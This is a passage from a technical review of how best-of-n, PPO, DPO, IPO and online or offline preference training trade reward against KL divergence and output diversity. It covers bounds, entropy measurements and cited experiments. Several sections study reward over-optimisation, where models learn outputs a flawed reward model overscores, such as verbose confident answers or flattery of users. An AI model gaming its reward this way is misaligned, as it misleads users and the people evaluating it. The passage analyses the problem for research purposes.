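Each extra nat of KL requires about 2.7 times as many draws. Rafailov and colleagues gave their PPO runs KL targets of 3 to 12 nats, so best-of-n would need between about 54 and 440,000 draws per response to match them. Using PPO and DPO checkpoints from early in training, when their KL is still 1 or 2 nats, would take much less compute. But that comparison wouldn't show how varied PPO and DPO outputs are at the KLs where developers usually stop.

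Methods with the same average KL can still distribute it differently across prompts. Best-of-16 has a KL of about 1.84 nats on every prompt with many possible responses. A PPO model with the same average might have a KL of 0.2 nats on some prompts and 6 on others, and so lose most of its variety on a minority of prompts.

### When the formula is too high

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that ln n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model. Researchers had long treated this formula as exact. In the paper's simplest example, the base model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n gives the bad answer only if all n draws are bad, so as n grows it approaches a model that always gives the good one. That model's KL divergence from the base model is ln 2, or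 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and rises without limit.

The formula fails here because the draws repeat, and once the best answer has been drawn, further draws can't improve on it. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ = one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, also expect the true KL to be almost at the bound for language models, because any single response is very improbable.

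Short factual questions are an exception. When Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula clearly overestimated the KL even when n was only about 20. They propose an estimate that uses ε, the reference model's probability of the selected response. It is close to the formula when nε is small and close to log(1/ε) when nε is large. The latter is the KL of a model that always gives that response.

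The error always puts best-of-n too far to the right on a plot of reward against KL, so frontiers that rely on the formula understate how much reward best-of-n gets per nat of KL.

### Almost the best win rate for its KL

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n is the exact optimum of the usual KL-penalised objective for an unusual reward. When each individual response has low probability, that reward is log u, where u is the response's percentile as a fraction, and the KL penalty weight β is 1/(n − 1). This reward penalises bad responses more than it favours excellent ones. Falling from the 50th percentile to the 25th lowers the reward as much as falling from the 100th to the 50th.

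To maximise win rate at a given KL, the reward should instead be u. The closed-form optimum then weights each response in proportion to exp(λu), where λ sets the KL. At 1.84 nats, this optimum has a win rate of 94.13%, compared with 94.12% for best-of-16. The two distributions are about 0.002 nats apart, so when each response is rare, best-of-n and a perfect win-rate optimiser should be equally diverse by any measure.

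Near-optimality is weaker evidence about diversity when there are few possible responses. Beirami and colleagues describe a model with three answers, ordered from worst to best, which it gives 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. They found that best-of-n and the optimum had very close curves of win rate against KL, although their distributions could differ greatly. The table compares the distributions for best-of-4 and the win-rate optimum with the same KL.

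| Distribution | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | KL (nats) | Win rate | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0 | 50% | 0.90 |
| Best-of-4 | 1% | 65% | 34% | 0.45 | 71.7% | 0.69 |
| Optimum | 4% | 55% | 41% | 0.45 | 72.4% | 0.82 |

The win rates differ by less than a percentage point, but the optimum has a fifth more entropy.

The gap can be larger because PPO maximises the average score, not the win rate, while best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a flawed reward model gives an enormous score to the one response in a thousand that flatters the user, and nearly equal scores to all the others. Best-of-16 returns a flattering response only when one is among its 16 draws, which happens 1.6% of the time. The policy that maximises average reward at the same KL divergence, 1.84 nats, would flatter the user 36% of the time. Most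 of best-of-16's KL divergence comes from favouring some of the other responses over others because of tiny differences in score, which would have almost no effect on the reward-maximising policy.

Best-of-16 and this optimum have exactly the same entropy if flattering responses, and high-scoring responses in general, are neither more nor less probable under the reference model than the rest. They also have the same KL, so only a measure of meaning would detect that one of them flatters the user in a third of its answers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that best-of-n is more robust to such flaws than standard preference training because it uses ranks.

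Soft best-of-n, the subject of *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), also uses the sizes of the scores. It picks one of the n draws at random, with higher-scoring draws more likely to be picked. With enough draws it approaches the optimum that PPO and DPO aim for, so it would be a useful baseline for their diversity. Its KL stays below log n, according to an upper bound listed in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), so it still needs many draws to move far from the reference model. Another variant, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of samples each time. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), its KL is within 0.007 nats of the optimum's when the reward is a quantile.

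### What best-of-n can do to variety

Best-of-n can return a text only if it is among the n draws, so it can't make any text more than n times as likely. PPO and DPO have no such limit. If the reference model gives a particular summary with probability e⁻⁵⁰, best-of-16 will essentially never return it. A trained model could give that summary about 4% of the time with a KL divergence of only 1.84 nats from the reference model.

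The limit does little to preserve variety of meaning, because many different texts can make the same point. If a tenth of the reference model's summaries blame the boyfriend, and the reward model ranks all of those above the rest, 81% of best-of-16 summaries will blame him. The share will stay at a tenth if the reward model instead prefers clear writing regardless of who is at fault, even though the KL divergence is 1.84 nats in both cases.

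Entropy is easier to estimate, even though no network computes best-of-n's probabilities. It equals the cross-entropy minus the KL. Researchers can estimate the cross-entropy by averaging −log π_ref over the selected responses, and the formula gives the KL. If −log π_ref averages 48 nats over the selected summaries, best-of-16 has an entropy of about 46.2 nats.

### Measurements on summaries

Kirk and colleagues ran the main study that measures diversity for both best-of-n and PPO, but it has no DPO model. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, and for instruction following they used existing LLaMA 7B-based models from the AlpacaFarm project. GPT-4 rated best-of-16's summaries above PPO's, and PPO's above the supervised model's. PPO did better than best-of-16 at following instructions.

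The diversity results cover only summaries. Initial tests on the instruction-following models showed no meaningful differences. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because their diversity measures suit short outputs. The PPO models also tended to write longer answers, which can distort the scores.

For LLaMA, the supervised model's 16 summaries of a post varied much more in wording and meaning than the PPO model's, but the two varied about equally in logic. The paper gives exact numbers for a second set of models, based on Meta's older OPT family, with n = 64 for best-of-n. The table shows results for the largest of these, which has 6.7 billion parameters, averaged over three ways of splitting the training data. Kirk and colleagues tabulate per-input scores only for the supervised and PPO models.

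| Measure | Supervised | Best-of-64 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input, wording (EAD) | 0.79 | – | 0.07 |
| Per-input, meaning (embedding distance) | 0.45 | – | 0.06 |
| Per-input, logic (NLI) | 0.06 | – | −1.54 |
| Across-input, wording (EAD) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Across-input, meaning (embedding distance) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Across-input, logic (NLI) | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The PPO model wrote almost the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the supervised model's and slightly more varied than best-of-64's. The across-input scores for best-of-n are therefore weak evidence of how varied its answers to one prompt are.

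PPO's outputs were less diverse across inputs in smaller models. With 1.3 billion parameters, the embedding distance between outputs was 0.68 for PPO, 0.71 for best-of-64 and 0.73 for the supervised model. With 125 million parameters, the distances were 0.63, 0.72 and 0.73. For LLaMA, best-of-16 outputs were at least as diverse across inputs as the supervised model's in wording and meaning, while PPO's were slightly less diverse.

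Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain PPO's loss of across-input diversity, because best-of-n used the same reward model without that loss. The argument would be stronger if both methods had reached the same KL divergence. By the formula, best-of-16 has a KL of at most 1.84 nats. The paper shows PPO's KL only as a training curve, on an axis that runs to 15. If the PPO model ended at 10 nats, best-of-n would have needed about 60,000 draws to match it. A PPO run with a much lower KL might have kept its across-input diversity too.

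Kirk and colleagues drew the best-of-16 candidates at temperature 0.7 because the results scored better in GPT-4's evaluation than those at temperature 1. The 1.84 nats is therefore the KL divergence from the supervised model at temperature 0.7, but they measured the supervised model's diversity at temperature 1. They don't report the KL divergence between the supervised model at these two temperatures.

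### A stronger KL penalty reduced diversity

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty would preserve diversity. They trained LLaMA summarisation models with PPO at penalty coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher penalties generally produced worse summaries, and they also reduced per-input diversity. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the penalty can't be used to trade performance for diversity.

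This is the opposite of what should eventually happen as β grows, because the optimum approaches the supervised model, which had far more varied summaries than the PPO models. So the models with strong penalties probably ended up far from their optimum. One possible reason is that the training code rescaled the advantages to a standard size in each batch. When a strong penalty holds the model near its starting point, the remaining differences in penalised reward may be mostly noise, and rescaling would give that noise as much influence as a real signal. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

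The paper plots KL for only one of the four settings, the main model's β of 0.05, so the sweep can't show how diversity changes with KL. If KL fell as β rose, PPO lost diversity while staying closer to the reference model, and a low KL would not guarantee diversity in practice. If the strongly penalised runs were unstable and ended up further from it, the result would fit the usual view that diversity falls as KL rises. The error bars show variation between posts, not between training runs, so it is also unclear whether a second set of runs would rank the settings in the same order.

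### Models trained to imitate best-of-n

Training a model to imitate best-of-n removes the need to draw n samples per response. It also lets researchers measure the model's KL and entropy directly.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews by minimising the reverse KL from the trained model to the best-of-n distribution. A simplified version of their objective is

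$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log F(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where F(y) is the probability that a draw from the reference model scores below y. PPO can maximise this like any other penalised reward, and n only sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger n costs nothing extra in training.

Best-of-n had the best trade-off between KL and either reward or win rate, even though the plots used the formula's upper bound for its KL. Among the trained models, the imitator accounted for half the points on the joint frontier for both win rate and average reward. DPO accounted for more of the win-rate frontier than PPO (42% against 4%) but less of the average-reward frontier (10% against 33%). PPO used a library's default settings, so the exact shares mean little, but the reversal still suggests another reason why published rankings of PPO and DPO conflict. Amini and colleagues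 compared the methods on reward, win rate and KL, but their main results include no measure of diversity.

Sessa and colleagues compared ways of training a model to imitate best-of-8 on news summaries. Minimising the forward KL amounts to supervised training on the responses best-of-8 selects, while minimising the reverse KL is a policy-gradient method. Training on the forward KL alone gained less reward, while training on the reverse KL alone left a larger forward KL from best-of-8, a sign that the model had dropped some of the responses best-of-8 gives. An equal mixture of the two did well on both reward and forward KL. This evidence is indirect because the main experiments don't measure diversity.

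Training a model to imitate best-of-n can also reach KLs that would take too much compute to reach by sampling. Best-of-2 applied to the output of best-of-2 is best-of-4, so ten perfect rounds of imitating best-of-2 would produce best-of-1,024, at 5.93 nats. On the news summaries, Sessa and colleagues found that repeated rounds gave essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL as imitating a larger n directly. A version of this method also got more reward per nat on Gemma 7B than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths. Measuring the variety of such a model's outputs would take the least compute of any way to compare something like best-of-n with PPO and DPO at 6 nats.

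However, the imitator's training loss could affect the answer. In the experiments in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to match larger ones on mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the small model's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever larger model it learned from. Each experiment was run only once, the teachers were ordinary models, and the loss applied to each token instead of to whole responses. If the pattern carries over, an imitator trained with reverse KL, like that of Amini and colleagues, would have less entropy than best-of-n. Low diversity in the imitator would then not be evidence of low diversity in best-of-n.

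## Does sampling online or offline change the result?

Training on fresh samples from the current model generally gets more reward per nat of KL divergence than training on a fixed dataset, even with the same loss. The effect on diversity is less certain. Online DPO and GRPO both lose a lot of token entropy when they train on mathematics, so using the DPO loss is not enough to preserve diversity. Offline DPO appeared to keep its entropy in the same experiment, but the entropy was measured on responses that the trained model had not written.

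PPO and offline DPO differ in both their loss and the source of their training responses, which is one reason the published PPO–DPO frontiers are hard to interpret. Separating the two effects requires training with the same loss on both online and offline responses.

### One loss with two sources of data

Tang and colleagues did this with IPO (identity preference optimization), a relative of DPO with a squared-error loss:

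$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios widens, but the IPO loss is lowest at a target gap. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, which means the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected response's is about 148 times what it was under the reference model. If the gap grows beyond that, the loss rises, so training shrinks the gap again.

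Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges to relabel the response pairs in four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They trained offline IPO directly on the relabelled pairs. For online IPO, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to label pairs of responses that the model being trained had just written. Both versions therefore depended on the same judgements.

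The 11-billion-parameter judge then compared each trained model's responses with those of a fixed, strong opponent on 2,048 prompts. Tang and colleagues estimated KL from one response for each of 256 prompts, using the same kind of low-noise estimator as Amini and colleagues did.

Online IPO generally had a higher win rate than offline IPO at equal KL, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was larger on the summarisation and helpfulness datasets than on the other two. Online IPO led even though it used only one setting while offline IPO used a sweep, but earlier work had tuned that one setting extensively for summarisation.

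Tang and colleagues did not measure output diversity, and it can't be inferred from the shared loss, because online and offline IPO have different optima. The IPO optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\mu)/\beta\big)$$

where P(y ≻ μ) is the probability that a judge prefers y to a response from μ, the source of the training responses. Offline, μ is the dataset. Online, it is the current model.

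In the hobby example, gardening has a reward of 3, the choir 2 and painting 0, and the reference model gives each equally often. If the dataset consists mostly of painting, gardening beats a typical response 95% of the time and the choir 88%. At β = 0.1, the optimum then gives gardening about twice as often as the choir. If an online model already answers "gardening" nearly every time, gardening beats a typical response 50% of the time and the choir 27%, and the ratio rises to about ten to one. Online training would have the narrower target in this case, at least at the same β. DPO's optimum, by contrast, is the same for any source of responses if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the fit is perfect.

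### Whether broader data explains the gap

An online run produces responses from hundreds or thousands of successive versions of the model, so it might do better simply because it covers more kinds of response. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every labelled pair from an online run and training a new model on the saved pairs.

Training a new model on the online run's pairs in their original order reproduced that run almost exactly, as expected, because the same updates from the same starting point lead to the same model. Training on the same pairs in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the results came close to those of the online run. A little shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling clearly lowered performance.

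This is probably because a pair from late in the run compares two responses that the starting model would hardly ever give. Learning which is better does little to improve the responses the starting model usually gives. Experiments with other datasets support this. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs from the supervised model and from two checkpoints of an online run, taken after 800 and 4,000 steps.

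| Source of the two responses in each pair | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, close to the supervised model | Hard to beat |
| Supervised model and 800-step model | Similar to the original, with the better choice depending on the dataset |
| 800-step model and 4,000-step model | Worse than pairs that included the supervised model |
| 4,000-step model for both | Win rate stayed low, slightly above the supervised model's |

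The 4,000-step model generated the best responses, but pairs of these responses made poor training data. Pairs that included responses from the starting model worked much better. This may partly explain why offline DPO did so well on film reviews, where Rafailov and colleagues generated the training pairs with the same model they then trained. In a comparison with PPO at matched KL, DPO would be at a disadvantage if its pairs came from a model other than the one being trained.

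The order of the data mattered less when Tang and colleagues used a simpler loss, which trained only on the preferred response of each pair and didn't make the other response less likely. With this loss, shuffled online data did about as well as online training. Larger models also made better use of shuffled data on two of three tasks. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training also shrank as models grew, but more slowly.

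Tang and colleagues tracked one quantity in these runs that bears on diversity, the log probability of each dataset's preferred responses relative to its value under the reference model. It fell in every run, and most steeply with offline IPO. This fall is a rough estimate of forward KL, which is the average fall in log probability over the reference model's own responses, because the reference model had learned to imitate the responses in these datasets. The estimate is probably low, since the probability of rejected responses tends to fall further.

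Offline IPO seems to have moved more probability away from the reference model's usual responses. Its outputs may not be less varied, since the probability could have spread over many new responses. The measurement also compares runs after the same number of training steps, when their reverse KLs may have differed.

### How offline DPO can abandon common answers

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO can fit its data almost perfectly and still have an arbitrarily large forward KL. An example about hobbies, adapted from their construction, shows how this can happen.

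Suppose the reference model answers "gardening" or "the choir" about half the time each, and "taxidermy" once in 10,000 times. All three answers should get the same reward, so the ideal model is the same as the reference model. DPO's implicit reward is correct for "gardening" and "the choir" but 10 points too high for "taxidermy". Averaged over the reference model's answers, the squared error is 10²/10,000, or 0.01, which looks like an excellent fit.

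The optimum multiplies each probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 0.1, the error multiplies taxidermy's probability by e¹⁰⁰ before rescaling, so the model recommends taxidermy almost every time. The model's reverse KL is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Its forward KL is about 90.8 nats, because the probabilities of gardening and the choir fell by a factor of e⁹⁰·⁸.

The problem gets worse if taxidermy is rarer. If its reference probability is one in 100 million and its implicit reward is 100 points too high, the average squared error falls to 0.0001, while the forward KL rises to about 980 nats and the reverse KL is only 18.4 nats. An error on a sufficiently rare response can therefore make the model produce that response almost every time while barely affecting the fit.

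Song and colleagues describe the problem as one of coverage. DPO needs what they call global coverage, which means that no candidate model gives any response more than a fixed multiple of its probability in the data. Their guarantee for online training needs such a limit only for models within a certain reverse KL of the reference model. In another of their examples, the reference model gives only two of three possible responses. A DPO model with a small error on those two puts some probability on the third, which makes its reverse KL infinite.

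These are worst cases, because they allow the error on one response to be unrelated to the errors on the others. A network's errors are usually related, since it scores similar responses similarly. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers, and trained DPO on comparisons between 50 of them. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among the 50. When they instead treated 500 responses as unrelated, DPO raised the average probability of the responses outside the data, regardless of their quality.

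### What online samples can and cannot repair

A PPO model that began to recommend taxidermy would soon produce it in a training sample. If it recommended taxidermy almost every time, the log ratio would be 9.2, and at β = 0.1 the trainer would subtract 0.92 from the reward. With an accurate reward model, taxidermy would then score below gardening and become rarer again. Offline DPO doesn't make this correction, because taxidermy never appears in its data.

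The correction fails if the reward model makes the same 10-point error, since 10 is far more than 0.92. Song and colleagues therefore assume that the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′, which developers can enforce by clipping it. The reverse KL of the optimum is then at most 2R′/β. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, this gives a fairly loose limit of 20 nats.

Their proof for online training covers only the reverse KL. At the exact optimum, the same limit applies to the forward KL, because no response's log ratio can be below −2R′/β. But training often stops short of the optimum, and a model can lose answers while its reverse KL stays low. A model that stops recommending the choir and always recommends gardening has a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats but an infinite forward KL.

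Once the model has stopped recommending the choir, online sampling can't easily restore that answer, because it no longer appears among the samples and the reward model never scores it. If every sample for a prompt is "gardening", a GRPO model learns nothing from that prompt. Fresh samples therefore help identify responses that the model gives too often, but not those it has stopped giving. A forward-KL penalty would detect the missing responses, since the trainer can estimate it from the reference model's responses. Song and colleagues cite several papers that add such a penalty to DPO.

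Their own method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a reverse-KL penalty instead. It applies the DPO loss to a fixed set of preference pairs and estimates the penalty from fresh samples, which need no preference labels. They compared it with DPO on Reddit summaries, using two sizes of Pythia model and three random seeds.

| Model | Method | KL (nats) | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
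| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

HyPO had a higher win rate at a much lower KL at both model sizes, so fresh samples can help even without new judgements of quality. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so DPO's KL of 69 nats is at least 1.3 nats per token. The total is also several times the highest KL target that Rafailov and colleagues set for PPO. Offline DPO can therefore move far from its reference model in ordinary use, even with β at 0.05.

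These numbers can't be used to tell whether DPO or HyPO produces more diverse outputs, because Song and colleagues compared them only on win rate, reward and KL. They also reported only one KL value for each method at each model size, so an earlier DPO checkpoint at 27 nats might have been as good as HyPO.

### Offline, semi-online and online training of one model

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online DPO with GRPO, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained separate models on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, and on requests from real chatbot users, with a reward model scoring the responses. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and scores from other language models on two benchmarks of open-ended instructions, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard.

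| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Moving DPO from offline to online raised every score, including a 30-point gain on AlpacaEval. The gap between online DPO and GRPO was much smaller, and each led on two benchmarks. On mathematics, refreshing the model that writes the responses only once every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update, scoring 58.9 on Math500 and 35.1 on AMC23. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling does no harm.

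The methods were not matched on KL. In the mathematics runs, the KL penalty coefficient β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO. Semi-online and online DPO also replaced their reference model during these runs with a recent copy of the model in training, so the penalty limited how far the model moved from that copy rather than from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Offline DPO and GRPO kept the original reference model throughout. Some of the online gain could therefore have come from moving further from the original model.

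Lanchantin and colleagues also logged the average entropy of the next-token distribution over the training responses. On mathematics, entropy fell substantially under semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO, although average response length stayed stable. It fell less on open-ended instructions, and they suggest this may be partly because a reward model gives graded scores instead of marking answers right or wrong.

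For offline DPO on mathematics, the logged entropy did not fall. But it was measured on responses sampled from the model before training, and Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide a fall. Suppose the original model solved a problem sometimes with geometry and sometimes with algebra, and the trained model always writes the same algebraic solution. The trained model's next-token entropy may still be high partway through an old geometric solution, even though the model would no longer begin one. Measuring entropy on new responses sampled from the trained model would show whether it fell.

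The form of the loss seems to matter little once training is online. In a further experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues tried a version of DPO that pairs every correct response with every incorrect one, and then added the GRPO loss to it. Neither change substantially affected reward or entropy compared with semi-online DPO. This evidence covers only token entropy on mathematics.

### Differences among online methods

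Lanchantin and colleagues made one GRPO update from each batch of samples. Reusing a batch for further updates usually reduces entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* compares GRPO, which went over each batch twice in smaller portions, with RLOO, which made a single update from the whole batch. Both were used to train Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated apps. Entropy fell by nearly 90% with GRPO and by considerably less with RLOO.

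GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, but RLOO does not. This division is unlikely to be the cause, because GRPO behaved almost identically without it.

In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit from making only one update per batch. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using either one or eight updates per batch. In both cases, entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and ended near zero.

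Two differences could reconcile these results. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, methods with one update per batch had a learning rate 2.8 times as high, which would partly offset the smaller change from making fewer updates. Their starting model was also specialized for mathematics, so it was more likely to already give better outputs higher probability. When a model does this, entropy falls even with one update per batch.

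Clipping rules also affect entropy. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% has an upper limit of 1.2%, while a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. The upper limit therefore restricts rare tokens, and making those more likely raises entropy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises ε to 0.28 for the upper limit and keeps it at 0.2 for the lower one. Xu and colleagues checked this explanation by estimating how each clipped token would have changed entropy. Tokens clipped at the upper limit would have tended to raise it, and those clipped at the lower limit would have tended to reduce it.

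In the experiments of *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, DAPO kept considerably more entropy than GRPO, and in some runs its entropy rose out of control. The number format also affected entropy. Common training software rounds log probabilities to a 16-bit format called bfloat16 before computing the ratio that PPO clips. Positive and negative rounding errors don't cancel when the software exponentiates them. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 multiply the ratio by 1.105 and 0.905, which average 1.005. The computed ratios are therefore slightly too high on average and reach the upper limit too soon, which has the opposite effect to DAPO's looser limit. After the researchers removed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose during training instead of collapsing as before.

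A developer can also control entropy directly. Xu and colleagues' method sorts tokens by whether their updates would raise or lower entropy, then rescales the two groups of updates so that their effects balance. If the updates in a batch would lower entropy by 3 units and raise it by 1, the method multiplies the entropy-lowering updates by 0.5 and the entropy-raising updates by 1.5, so each group contributes 1.5 units. Of the methods they compared, it had the most stable entropy and the best overall results on six mathematics benchmarks.

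Both papers track entropy over training steps, so a method that keeps more entropy may just be diverging more slowly from its starting model. Plotting the same runs against KL would show how much of the entropy difference remains at equal KL.

### Entropy bonuses without a KL penalty

Lanchantin and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler remedy, an added reward for entropy. They tested four strengths of this bonus with semi-online DPO on mathematics and found it difficult to keep entropy stable. A fixed bonus can be too weak early in training and too strong later.

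The problem is worse if the entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that online training without the penalty over-optimised the reward model and had unstable KL, even at low learning rates. SimPO, an offline method related to DPO, also has no reference model, and its loss can be derived from a similar entropy-based objective, yet it performs well.

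A rough calculation shows how the reference model in a KL penalty keeps nonsense from dominating the output. With an entropy bonus of weight α and no KL penalty, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is its reward. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about e⁵⁴¹ different texts of 50 tokens. If e¹⁵⁰ of them are fluent, nonsense texts outnumber fluent ones by a factor of about e³⁹¹. At α = 0.1, fluent texts would then need a reward about 39 points higher to make up half of the output. With a KL penalty, the reference model's tiny probabilities for nonsense texts offset their greater number.

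An offline loss has the same weakness in principle, but it only compares responses in the dataset, nearly all of which are fluent. Training also starts from a fluent model and may end before the model drifts into nonsense. An online model trains on its own samples, including mistakes that the reward model scores too highly. The entropy bonus pushes it to keep producing unusual text, on which the reward model is least reliable. Pan and colleagues' online mathematics run became unstable in a similar way.

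## How do checkpoint selection, length and sampling temperature affect the comparison?

The choice of checkpoint can change which of two methods looks more diverse. In the invented example below, PPO's final model is more diverse than DPO's, but DPO is more diverse when both have a KL of 6 nats. Even a comparison at equal KL can mislead if the methods' responses differ in length, if researchers measure KL and diversity at different sampling temperatures, or if one method's KL comes mostly from a few prompts.

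### Quality peaks before training ends

According to Lambert, when a training run over-optimises, the reward usually keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. The model has learned to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly, such as verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy, with either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold reward rose and then fell as KL grew. With d as the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

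$$R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. PPO's peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the derivative is zero.

Gold reward can be nearly flat around its peak. With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.5, PPO's gold reward is 1.31 at 4 nats, 1.36 at its peak of 7.4 nats and 1.31 again at 12 nats. A researcher who picks the checkpoint with the best measured win rate could therefore land anywhere in that range because of noise. The checkpoint with the best proxy reward is usually near the end of training, at a higher KL. Wu and colleagues' highest-reward checkpoints on Anthropic HH, for example, were at 7 nats for PPO and 12 for online DPO.

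The position of the peak also depends on the reward model. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same *a* for every proxy size, while *b* fell as the proxies grew, so the peak moved to a higher KL. The size of the model being trained mattered much less, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a newer law that accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments with best-of-n and direct reweighting of the reference model's probabilities. If PPO and DPO train on different amounts of data, their best checkpoints could be at different KLs for that reason alone.

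According to Lambert, over-optimisation is much less common when a program checks the answers. The last checkpoint of a mathematics run is therefore less likely to be past the run's peak performance, but its KL still depends on when training stopped.

### A KL penalty or an early stop

To get a PPO model at 6 nats, one can either choose a KL penalty that makes the run settle there or train with a weaker penalty and stop when the run reaches 6 nats. Gao and colleagues found that the choice made no difference to gold reward, since the curves of gold reward against KL overlapped when they varied the penalty coefficient. A penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, but without any measurable gain in gold reward. They describe the effect of the penalty as "akin to early stopping", but warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

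They did not compare the diversity of penalised and early-stopped models. Theory gives some reason to expect a difference, because a penalised run that converges should keep equally rewarded responses in their original proportions, whereas a run stopped early could have any distribution that training passed through. Until someone tests this, a matched comparison should state how each model reached its KL divergence.

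Gao and colleagues also argue against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, because PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve and to over-optimise. Changes unrelated to the reward can add KL without any gain, while a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

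A comparison at matched KL is still useful, but the objection limits what it can show. At 6 nats, best-of-n could be past its peak while PPO is still improving. The diversity comparison would then be between an over-optimised method and an under-trained one, so researchers also need to know how good the responses are.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO's quality also rises and then falls, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a relative of DPO whose loss falls to zero once the preferred response leads the rejected one by a set margin. For each combination of size and method, they tried seven values of β and evaluated four intermediate checkpoints as well as the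 final one.

Runs with a weak KL constraint reached their best win rates after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, reached much higher KLs than the others under the same constraints and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also fitted these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL and about the same as that of a quadratic in the square root of KL.

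The win rates came from 256 prompts, so each has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which makes it hard to identify the best checkpoint of a single run.

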